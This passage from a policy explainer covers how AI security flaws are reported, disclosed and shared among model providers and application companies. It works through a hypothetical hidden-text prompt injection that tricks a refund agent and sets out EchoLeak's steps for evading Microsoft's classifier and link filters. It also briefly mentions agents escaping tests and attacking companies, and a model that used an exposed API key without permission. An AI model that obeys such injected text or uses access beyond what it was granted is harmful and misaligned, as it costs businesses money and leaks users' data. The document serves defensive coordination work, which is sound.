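| Customers | Conditions that weaken the model, logging on their account, recommended settings | Builders can adapt their products |
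| Named contacts | Working attacks, details of weaknesses without a fix | A few people can test their defences before attackers learn the method |

Some details should not be shared at any tier, such as the exact score at which a filter blocks a message. Most application companies could not use that number, but it would help an attacker keep messages just below the threshold.

Security teams already label such tiers with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so readers can share it freely. TLP:AMBER limits information to the recipient's organisation and any clients who need it, so the application company could warn the retailer. TLP:RED limits it to the individual recipients. The labels record an agreement but don't stop anyone from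 forwarding a file.

If anyone with a credit card can open an account, attackers can become customers, so the customer tier gives less protection than it seems to. A provider that sells this way should either limit the tier to information it could tolerate attackers reading or restrict it to companies whose identity it has checked.

Providers will tend to fill the named-contact tier with people at their largest customers. Small application companies may need the information more, since they are less likely to have their own security staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standard framework for deciding who gets access to advanced cyber capabilities. Providers could publish similar criteria for deciding who gets sensitive security information. They could also run the secret attacks against a small company's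 test system and report which ones succeeded, without sharing the attacks' text.

Those who do receive working attacks should get them through an encrypted channel, with a date by which to delete them. The provider can vary each copy slightly to help trace a leak. The application company should make sure nobody sends the file to the support address, where the agent would read it.

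## Reporting a weakness and deciding where to fix it

A tester at the application company sends the blender email to a test copy of the retailer's agent, and the agent requests a $180 refund. She has to find out which company can fix this. If she forwards only the email to the model provider, an engineer there may try it three times, see nothing go wrong and close the report.

### Turning an attack into a report

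An application company or an outside researcher can follow the same seven steps:

1. **Reproduce the attack safely.** The tester uses a payment system that records refunds without paying them. An outside researcher should use only their own accounts and stop once they have proved the flaw, as Anthropic's public bounty policy requires.
2. **Record the set-up.** This includes the exact model version, hosting platform, reasoning mode, filters, system prompt, tool descriptions, the agent's saved notes and the full email with its white text. A conversation number helps the provider find its own logs.
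3. **Measure how often it works.** A single success shows that the attack is possible, but not whether it works once in two tries or once in 200.
4. **Isolate the cause.** The tester changes one part of the system at a time and repeats the attack.
5. **Report it.** Each company that can change something gets the evidence for its own part.
6. **Agree on a publication date.** The date should leave time for a fix, and both sides should say what happens if the fix is late.
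7. **Retest the fix.** The tester uses reworded versions as well as the original, because a fix may block only the original wording.

Careful records matter because AI flaws are hard to reproduce. Google's 2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, describes how staff failed to reproduce some flaws even with a well-written report and a screen recording. Closely related models respond differently, and later tuning can make a flaw disappear and come back. When an attack fails, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

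An attack that works 1% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about 82% of the time. If the tester reports the rate, the provider knows how many times to try reproducing the attack. The rate also determines how many retests a fix needs. If the fix did nothing, an attack that used to work 30% of the time would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. For an attack that worked 1% of the time, equally strong evidence that the fix works takes about 350 failures in a row.

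The first report should go to whoever can stop the harm soonest. The application company can turn off automatic refunds the same afternoon, while a provider may need weeks to retrain a model. An outside researcher should therefore start with the application company, which also has the system prompt and tools needed for step 4.

A provider's secrecy rules can conflict with a contract. Anthropic supports publication, but asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw until it gives written permission. An application company that reports a flaw under those rules may also have promised to warn the retailer, so its contract with the provider should allow that warning.

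### Finding out which part failed

Suppose the application company hasn't yet built the warehouse check. The tester runs the attack 200 times in each of five set-ups and counts how often the model requests the refund. The bare model gets a one-line instruction to deal with the email. It also gets a dummy refund tool, because it couldn't request a refund without one. The numbers are invented.

| Set-up | Result in 200 runs |
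|---|---|
| Complete product | 60 refund requests (30%) |
| Bare model with a dummy refund tool | 12 refund requests (6%) |
| The same, with the application's system prompt | 58 refund requests (29%) |
| Complete product without the refund tool | No refunds, but 61 replies promise one |
| Complete product on another provider's model | 44 refund requests (22%) |

Adding the system prompt raises the rate from 6% to 29%, about the same as for the complete product. The tester reads the prompt and finds the line "When the warehouse confirms a return, refund the customer immediately." The white paragraph fits that line because it poses as a note from the warehouse. The attack also works on a second provider's model, so changing providers would not solve the problem.

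The bare model still fails in 6% of runs, and the application's prompt can't be responsible for those failures. In the run without the refund tool, the model still treats the blender as returned, but it has no way to issue a payment.

Both companies therefore have something to fix. The application company should rewrite the line, remove the white text and build the warehouse check. The provider should get the bare-model test, which it can repeat without seeing the application company's system prompt.

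Either company could stop this particular email on its own. But a fix by the application company alone leaves other products on the model exposed, and if only the provider acts, the application will still make a payment the next time a paragraph fools the model.

Other results would point elsewhere:

| Result | Likely cause | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model fails as often as the product | The model | Provider; application company limits the damage meanwhile |
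| The bare model resists but fails with the application's prompt | The prompt | Application company; provider too, if many customers write similar prompts |
| The model resists even with the prompt, but the product fails | Saved notes, the way the harness presents the email, or a filter that is off | Application company or hosting platform |
| Removing the tool stops the loss | The tool relies on the model's word | Application company |
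| Without the tool, the agent sends a gift voucher instead | The agent has too much access | Application company |
| Another provider's model also fails | The application's design, or a weakness that models share | Application company and both providers |
| Another provider's model resists | A weakness of the first model, or wording that happens to suit it | First provider; application company still checks its tools |

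The last row is the easiest to misread. An attacker who developed his paragraph against one model has fitted it to that model, so its failure on another shows only that this wording doesn't work there, and a revised version might. A difference as small as 60 successes versus 58 could also easily be due to chance.

### What the bounty programmes accept

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems that don't qualify as ordinary security bugs. Anthropic's public policy dates from May. Google has had a separate programme for its AI products since October 2025, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of its assistant.

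| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent, does harm or leaks data, and works at least 50% of the time | Not in the public programme; private programme for biology |
| Anthropic | Not named; the public programme covers infrastructure and code | Not in the public programme; separate email address, and private programme for biology |
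| Google | Accepted if it leads to data theft or harmful actions | Not accepted; users can report them through the product |
| Microsoft | Accepted if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | Harmful content goes through a separate category of report |

Two accounts of Google's rules seem to conflict, but they can both be right if Google pays according to the harm and not the technique. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported at the launch that prompt injections were out of scope. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a 2026 conference abstract by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection among the flaws the program covers. An injection that makes an assistant talk like a pirate earns nothing, while one that changes a victim's account in a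 flagship product can earn $20,000.

Microsoft also bases severity on harm. Its severity classification rates an injection as critical if it steals another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". A critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection earns $8,000 with a complete report and $800 with an incomplete one, so skipping step 2 could reduce the reward.

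OpenAI's 50% threshold helps its staff because they can confirm an attack that meets it in a few tries, but it is a poor measure of danger. The blender email works 30% of the time on the complete product, so it would miss the threshold, yet a customer who sent ten independent versions would have a 97% chance of getting at least one refund. The threshold is also hard to apply with few runs, since an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten tries.

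The private programmes pay more. OpenAI (2026) offers up to $50,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across a whole set of forbidden biology questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 and gives testers free access to a model with its current classifiers. Both require testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it permits disclosure, so an application company using the same model may never learn what testers found.

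The blender email doesn't fit any of the four public programmes well. OpenAI's and Google's programmes cover the companies' own products. Microsoft's excludes flaws in applications that users create, and its bounty for a hacking event this spring also excluded user-created agents with an insecure design. Anthropic's covers the company's own systems. Anthropic also holds users responsible for some results of their settings, for example if they let its coding tool, Claude Code, edit files without asking and other software then runs those files.

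The bare model's 6% failure rate isn't a flaw in one of the provider's own products. It isn't a jailbreak either, because providers don't train models to refuse refunds. The application company should therefore send the result to the security contact named in its agreement with the provider, and not expect a reward. The company also needs its own reporting address, because no provider's bounty will pay an outsider who discovers that the warehouse check is missing.

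### The complaint that flaws are "not our problem"

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, published in April, accuses AI vendors of avoiding responsibility. Its author's company reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. Attackers could use the flaws to steal data, exploit AI browsers or plant false memories. The vendors "almost universally" replied that this was not their problem, because they were responsible only for the model.

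The article doesn't name the vendors, describe the individual flaws or quote the replies in full, so readers can't check whether the refusals were reasonable. The company looks for such flaws and presumably benefits if customers worry about them. Some refusals may predate OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in late March.

Providers have given reasons for refusing to pay for jailbreaks. Google listed three in 2024:

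- A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who typed it, so the harm to others is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing all of them may be impossible.

In its 2024 rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI similarly said that problems with a model's safety aren't separate bugs that someone can fix directly, and that they often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a form instead. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) argues that the company's in-product feedback tool suits such reports better because it records the model version and the user's context.

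These are good reasons not to pay a fixed price per jailbreak, but they are much weaker for indirect prompt injection, where the victim is someone other than the attacker and the application often has a specific fault that an engineer can fix. The rules of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now reflect this difference. Google said that about one in six of the first 140 or so AI reports it received led a product team to make a change, roughly the same rate as for its other bugs. That is one company's account from two years ago, but it is inconsistent with vendors refusing nearly every report.

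The complaint is stronger for flaws that involve two companies. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose public bounty doesn't accept jailbreaks. Each rule makes sense on its own, but a researcher who jailbreaks Copilot through a weakness in OpenAI's model could follow both and earn nothing. Both companies have other channels for reporting harmful content, so someone may still read the report, but the researcher has much less incentive to write it carefully.

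The article proposes to fix this by dividing duties as cloud companies do. An organisation that builds an agent would be responsible for the agent's design and data flows, so the application company would be responsible for the missing warehouse check. To avoid a silent refusal, the application company's contract could require the provider to answer each report by a set date, saying whether it will fix the flaw, pass it on or do nothing, and why.

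### EchoLeak, from report to publication

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the firm Aim Security, found that a single email could make it leak confidential data without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, mostly from Aim's account:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary request to a person. This gets it past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. The email also asks for its own existence to be kept out of any answer.
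2. The employee later asks Copilot about, say, a project. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an image link whose web address contains confidential details. Microsoft's filter removed links in the usual format, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. Loading it would send the address, and the secret in it, to the attacker's server.
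5. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites. The attacker gets around it by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service, which is on the approved list.

The provider and the application company could each have broken this chain. A better-trained model might have ignored the email at step 3, but training would not have closed the route through Teams. The changes that Reddy and Gujral mention were in the application. Copilot began to strip such links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work. Without those changes, another email that fooled the model could have used the same route.

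Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited to publish until 11 June, the day Microsoft's advisory came out. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

Researchers who report ordinary software flaws often set a deadline of 90 days. In this case, the deadline would have expired by the start of May, before the repair was complete, and publication would have given attackers a method that still partly worked. But waiting indefinitely removes the pressure on the vendor to finish. A sensible compromise is a deadline that researchers extend only if the vendor shows progress. The second round of problems also shows why step 7 calls for variants of the attack.

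EchoLeak's data theft took place only in the researchers' demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a product in real use. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all exploit a combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two would flag the same combination.

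### Why a model's weakness rarely gets a number

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. A typical entry names the product, the affected versions and the type of flaw, which lets customers check whether they need to update.

Even EchoLeak doesn't fully fit this format. Its record, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), marks the product as an "exclusively hosted service" and has a dash instead of a version number, so customers can't look up which version they had. The CVE number still links Microsoft's advisory, Aim's research and the severity ratings.

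Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affected data integrity, but the database's score included neither effect. Experts can therefore disagree about how far an injection's damage reaches even when they agree on what happened.

A weakness in a model's behaviour fits a numbered catalogue much less well. A given version of a refund tool either checks the warehouse before paying or doesn't, and a developer can add the check if it is missing. But a model may accept false claims about returns 6% of the time in one set-up and 29% in another. The provider may reduce both rates without bringing either to zero, so there would be no clear point at which to mark the weakness as fixed. Attackers can also exploit the same weakness with endless different wordings,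 and the people running the catalogue would have to decide which of them deserve a separate number.

Severity is just as hard to assign to a weakness in a model alone, because the harm depends on the application that uses the model. A score would have to assume a particular application, and most of the people reading it would be running a different one.

For behaviour like this, a *flaw report* that states a rate and its conditions is more useful than a bare number. The tester's report to the provider might read:

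| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Accepts a false claim that goods have come back, and requests a refund |
| Model and settings | Version 4.2, reasoning mode on, no input filter |
| Rate | 12 of 200 runs, with a one-line instruction and a dummy tool |
| What raises the rate | A system prompt that tells the model to act on warehouse messages: 58 of 200 |
| Other models | One other provider's model also failed, in the complete product |
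| Possible harm | Up to $180 per blender; more where an agent has higher limits |
| What the application company has done | Turned off automatic refunds; warehouse check due in two weeks |
| Request to the provider | Repeat the test, reply within ten working days, and say whether other customers need a warning |
| Counts as improved | No more than 2 of 200 runs, including reworded versions |

The two companies need to agree on the last row before the provider starts work. Otherwise the provider may regard a fall from 6% to 3% as a success while the application company still thinks the flaw is open. In 200 runs, that would be a fall from 12 successful attacks to 6, which is small enough to arise by chance. The companies may need to run the test 1,000 times to agree on whether anything has changed.

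## Sharing attack information among many companies

The tester's report helps one provider improve one model, but the blender customer can still send his email to other shops, including shops whose agents run on other models with the same weakness. The companies behind those agents need *threat information*, knowledge about attacks that others can use to defend themselves. Six large AI companies have agreed to exchange it privately. Most of the schemes that would include application companies are still drafts, demonstrations or plans.

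### What companies can share

A company that has caught the blender email could share six kinds of information. The durations in the table are rough because they depend on how quickly attackers and defenders adapt.

| Kind | In the blender case | How long it stays useful | Who can act on it | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack example | The full text of the email | Weeks or months, until providers train against it | Anyone with a test system | High: attackers can send it the same day |
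| Technical indicator | The sender's email address | Hours or days | Anyone with a mail filter | Low: the attacker learns that someone has noticed him |
| Description of a technique | "Invisible text poses as a note from the warehouse" | Months or years | Anyone whose agent reads outside text; providers | Moderate: some attackers will not have thought of it |
| Detection rule | "Flag text in the same colour as its background" | Until attackers learn to avoid it | Companies with similar logs or filters | Moderate: attackers can rewrite the email until the rule misses it |
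| Test | Fifty reworded emails and a check for refund requests | Until models have trained on it | Providers and application companies | High: it contains working attacks |
| Near miss | The agent requested a refund and the warehouse check refused it | As long as others build similar agents | Companies with similar agents | Moderate: it embarrasses the company and shows attackers which check to target |

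Some detection rules work better than others after attackers learn about them. An attacker who learns of the rule about coloured text can switch to tiny print, but rewording his email won't get him past a rule that flags any refund request for an order with no return on record.

If recipients use a model to summarise incoming threat information, the sender should put attack examples in a separate file that no agent opens automatically.

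Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says near misses may be the most valuable attack information to share. He argues that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

But near misses are also numerous. If the retailer receives 500 malicious emails a month and the model resists 99% of them, 495 attacks fail at the first defence. Reporting them all would make it hard to notice the five that got past the model and reached the warehouse check. A sensible rule is to report a near miss only when at least one defence failed.

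The sooner a warning arrives, the more money it saves. Suppose the blender customer tries two of forty shops a day and each pays him $180. If a warning reaches the other shops at the end of day 4 and they act at once, he collects $1,440 from eight shops. If it arrives at the end of day 14, he collects $5,040 from 28. If he writes to all forty on the same afternoon, the warning comes too late for this campaign, though a description of the technique could still help with the next one.

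### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best-established exchange belongs to the largest model providers. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

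- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and poisoned training data;
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including likely attackers, routes of attack and technical indicators;
- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

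The agreement is narrower than the first two categories suggest. The Forum designed it to manage risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It clearly covers a jailbreak that unlocks instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not an attack that gets someone a free blender.

Competitors who exchange information risk breaking competition law, so the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of sharing and its legal protections. It says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with competition law, but it describes these systems too generally for another industry group to copy them. Some legal doubt remains. The Forum's executive director told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June that effective sharing depends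 on clear guidance about what competition and export control law allow (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on *dual-use prompts*, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum says the exchange has helped members make their models safer. It doesn't say how many reports members shared or how long it took to fix the problems reported, and it gives no example of an attack that a warning stopped, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the exchange has made.

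#### Does any of it reach application companies?

There is no public sign that application companies outside the membership receive anything directly. The 2025 announcement restricted the exchange to member firms. In February the Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also plans to share tools that would benefit other organisations but are too sensitive to publish, though it did not say who would get them.

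Application companies get some benefit indirectly. If Anthropic learns of a jailbreak from OpenAI and trains Claude to resist it, every product built on Claude improves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run hosting platforms, so they could use what they learn to improve the filters on them. But the application company wouldn't know that the defence had changed or why, so it couldn't add its own check for the attack.

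Restricting who receives attack information is well justified for jailbreaks for biology questions. A company that supplies a kitchen shop's chatbot has no use for them, and each extra recipient could leak them. The restriction is harder to justify for general prompt injection techniques, which application companies are often in the best position to stop.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second proposal would include application companies. On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that Nvidia launched in July 2026, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for collecting incidents and near misses, warning affected organisations, finding controls that fail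 repeatedly and recommending improvements.

Reviews would cover an agent's model and everything around it, including tools, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. Their purpose is to learn from failures rather than assign blame. Representatives of different parts of the industry would govern the exchange so that no single vendor or sector controlled its findings. The same processes would apply to open and proprietary systems. Where appropriate, SAFE would publish reusable tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies, recommended configurations and guidance on responding to incidents.

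Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give more detail on what the draft would require of members:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| Within 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of data |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| Within 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, where security and legal limits allow |
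| Within 90 days | Report on the repair |

Members would report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. These terms reflect the incidents of last summer, when agents escaped from tests and attacked real companies. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an incident even if its agent mistook the real world for a simulation.

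The blender refund fits none of these descriptions because the agent uses a permitted tool, on the retailer's own payment system, and reveals nothing confidential. If the email had made the agent send out shoppers' addresses, the incident would qualify. Application companies that want to learn about fraudulent refunds should ask the alliance to add losses caused by prompt injection.

SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. One weakness is that SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that discloses its own mistakes, whereas American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares an agent's harness to a flight recorder, because everything the agent does passes through it. In the retailer's case, the application company runs the harness, so an exchange without application companies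 would often lack the best evidence.

SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. The alliance has made more progress on shared tests. In December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and alliance partners to assess and reduce models' security risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Application companies could use those tests to help choose a model, but not to learn about new attacks as they happen.

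SAFE membership is open to companies that build on models. GitLab, which makes software development tools and runs its own AI agents, announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it had joined. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the providers' own exchange, so SAFE would begin without two thirds of the Forum's members. Microsoft belongs to both and could share lessons between them, as far as the Forum's confidentiality rules allow.

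### Other channels

In October 2024, MITRE opened a scheme for sharing AI incidents. MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Organisations submit incidents, and participants receive anonymised versions. Anonymity would suit the retailer, which may want to warn others without revealing that it refunded 50 blenders that were never returned. Outsiders can't easily judge how much participants exchange, because only participants receive the records.

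Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that public awareness of vulnerability coordinators such as MITRE is limited, so many people who find flaws may not know about MITRE. They surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the systems ask for different details and classify harms differently. A researcher whose attack works on a dozen companies' models might spend a day or more filling in forms.

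Their tool, FLARE-AI, turns one report into a machine-readable file that the reporter can address to several developers, coordinators and databases. It requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing only the relevant ones. It launched in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations.

The US government plans its own *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC) for AI. An ISAC lets organisations in one industry exchange warnings, as Health-ISAC does for health care. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director, Cybersecurity Dive reported in February. That month an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's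 *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

Progress since then seems slow. In November a White House task force discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CISA isn't on the task force, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency.

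Application companies might get little from the centre even if it opens. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), for example, recommends a centre that connects leading AI developers with national security agencies. US application companies can already use the voluntary sharing playbook that CISA published in January 2025 for AI providers, developers and adopters, but it offers guidance, which is much less than a regular supply of warnings.

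Providers publish threat reports that anyone can read. Meserole cites Anthropic's August 2025 report, which describes unskilled criminals making and selling ransomware with AI, and a November 2025 report from Google about malware that, while running, uses a model to write harmful code. These reports mostly concern people who use models to attack others. They can help an application company recognise misuse of its product, but they contain less information about attacks on the product itself.

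OpenAI has also begun to report failures of its own models sooner. In September it published six incidents from the previous six months and said it would release such reports even before it had fully fixed the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one incident, a model answering a routine question found an exposed API key and used it without permission. Although no attacker was involved, application companies can still use the report by checking for passwords and keys in the files their agents can access.

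For the retailer's application company, the channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Who receives the information | State | Use to the application company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies | In use | Indirect, through better models and filters |
| SAFE | Members, and the public for some findings | Draft | It can comment on the draft and apply to join the alliance |
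| MITRE | Participants | Open since 2024 | It can submit incidents |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients chosen by the reporter | Demonstration in July 2026 | It can prepare one report for several recipients |
| US centre for AI | Undecided | Planned | None yet |
| Public threat reports | Everyone | Published from time to time | Descriptions of techniques, mostly for misuse |

### How experts rank information sharing

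For *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda published in July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what the field should do first. After interviews with senior specialists, 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the proposals at a workshop. Seven more experts rated how hard each proposal would be to carry out.

Participants' average ratings placed information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Sharing ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, which compared its importance rating with the effort required and with how much others were already doing. Effort included the difficulty of coordinating many organisations, which may explain its lower rank. A much simpler option, a curated public collection of tools and guidance, ranked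 first for cost-effectiveness.

The ranking shows that informed people consider sharing valuable, but it doesn't measure whether sharing stops attacks. With 14 people scoring, items next to each other on the list may differ very little. The agenda also focuses on the most capable AI systems and threats from foreign governments, so its experts weren't comparing the best ways to protect a shop's refunds.

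Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand its market. Information sharing isn't among the examples they give, so this conflict of interest matters less here than for the agenda's proposals on testing.

### Objections to sharing

A company can benefit from others' warnings without contributing any of its own. Writing a useful record may take an engineer a day, while reading one takes ten minutes, so each company has a reason to wait for others to write them. At a conference in Prague, a questioner asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether members of the Open Secure AI Alliance would really share with rivals. He conceded that commercial pressures would always make some companies ask whether sharing was in their interest, but pointed to the number of participants.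 However, joining is much easier than reporting a failure, so the number of participants doesn't show how many will share.

Free riding does less damage to an exchange of attack records than to a shared fund, because reading a record doesn't use it up. A five-person firm that reads every warning and never writes one still makes its shops harder to rob. But too few companies may contribute. An exchange could encourage contributions by giving contributors new records a few days earlier, though that would leave small firms that don't contribute exposed for longer. It could also make contributing much easier, for example by accepting a report with six fields.

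An attack can contain customers' private data. The blender email contains a name, an address and an order number, and SAFE's draft would have members preserve prompts, tool calls and credentials. A company can keep that evidence itself and share a version with the personal details replaced. It should rerun the attack with the edited version, since an email with a made-up order number might no longer work. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December, which would make the legal position of voluntary schemes less certain. The US government's approach to AI cyber risks relies heavily on the voluntary sharing that this law enables, according to CNAS (2026).

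Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing attack information than it may seem. A description of an attack hidden in an email as white text doesn't reveal prices, customers or product plans, and an exchange can refuse records that do. Members should also decide separately how to respond, because if forty application companies agreed to stop using one provider, a regulator might well treat that as a boycott.

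Companies still worry that discussing their failures could have legal consequences. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new US government council lacks the liability protections of its predecessor, which had reassured executives about competition law and regulators. The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing will be enough without such protections. A week after the draft appeared, an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but no company had yet had to report an embarrassing incident under it.

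A false report can also do harm, whether someone submits it by mistake or an attacker submits it on purpose. Suppose someone submits a rule that blocks every email claiming that the warehouse has confirmed a return, and 2% of honest emails make that claim. If forty shops use the rule and each receives 10,000 honest emails a month, it would block 8,000 honest emails a month across all the shops.

An exchange can reduce this risk by checking reports before passing them on. The US government already has a similar system for ordinary software flaws that AI tools discover, called Gold Eagle, which CISA and the Treasury launched in August. It helps to validate reports and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). However, checking takes time, and a warning about a live campaign may be worthless after two days. The exchange could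 send out urgent records immediately, labelled "unconfirmed", and recipients could run any new rule for a week without letting it block anything.

Attackers may join the exchange or steal shared records from a member. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a given record, the chance that at least one would leak it would be about 6% with six members and 70% with 120. The alliance vets applicants to reduce this risk, and Weatherford said in October that hundreds of companies were waiting. Vetting keeps out some attackers but doesn't prevent leaks by careless employees at honest companies.

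Companies could therefore share mitigations, the more robust detection rules and descriptions of attack techniques widely, but share attack examples only within small groups that have test systems.

### A sample record

The retailer's application company might send the record below to others after its tests. The record uses the invented results from the tester's report, and in this example the provider has since repeated the test on its own model.

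| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection. Text that a person can't see poses as a note from the warehouse and claims that goods have come back |
| Affected versions | Version 4.2 of the provider's model, with reasoning mode on and no filter on emails. One other provider's model also failed. Other versions not tested |
| Conditions | The agent reads emails from the public, can request refunds, and has a standing instruction to act on messages from the warehouse |
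| Success rate | 60 of 200 runs (30%) in the complete product; 12 of 200 (6%) on the bare model with a dummy refund tool. The wording was fixed, so an attacker who adapts may do better |
| Detection | Text in the same colour as its background; refund requests for orders with no return on record |
| Mitigation | Make the refund tool check the warehouse record before paying. Also remove invisible text and delete the standing instruction |
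| Confirmation | The provider has repeated the bare-model test |
| Handling restriction | This record: TLP:GREEN. The email's text: named contacts only, TLP:RED |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or the next model version if that comes sooner |

TLP:GREEN lets recipients share the record within their professional community but not publish it. The record omits the retailer's name, the customer's details and the exact wording of the system prompt because other companies don't need them. The review date gives someone a reason to check whether the record still applies.

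The conditions field lets a reader decide quickly whether the record is relevant to their company. A company whose agent only answers questions about opening hours can ignore it. A company that builds agents for garden furniture shops can search its system prompts for a similar instruction, then ask its test system to refund a bench that nobody has returned. If the refund goes through, the company should turn off automatic refunds until its tool checks that the warehouse has received the item, even if the company's model isn't listed in the record.

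## Keeping defences current when models and features change

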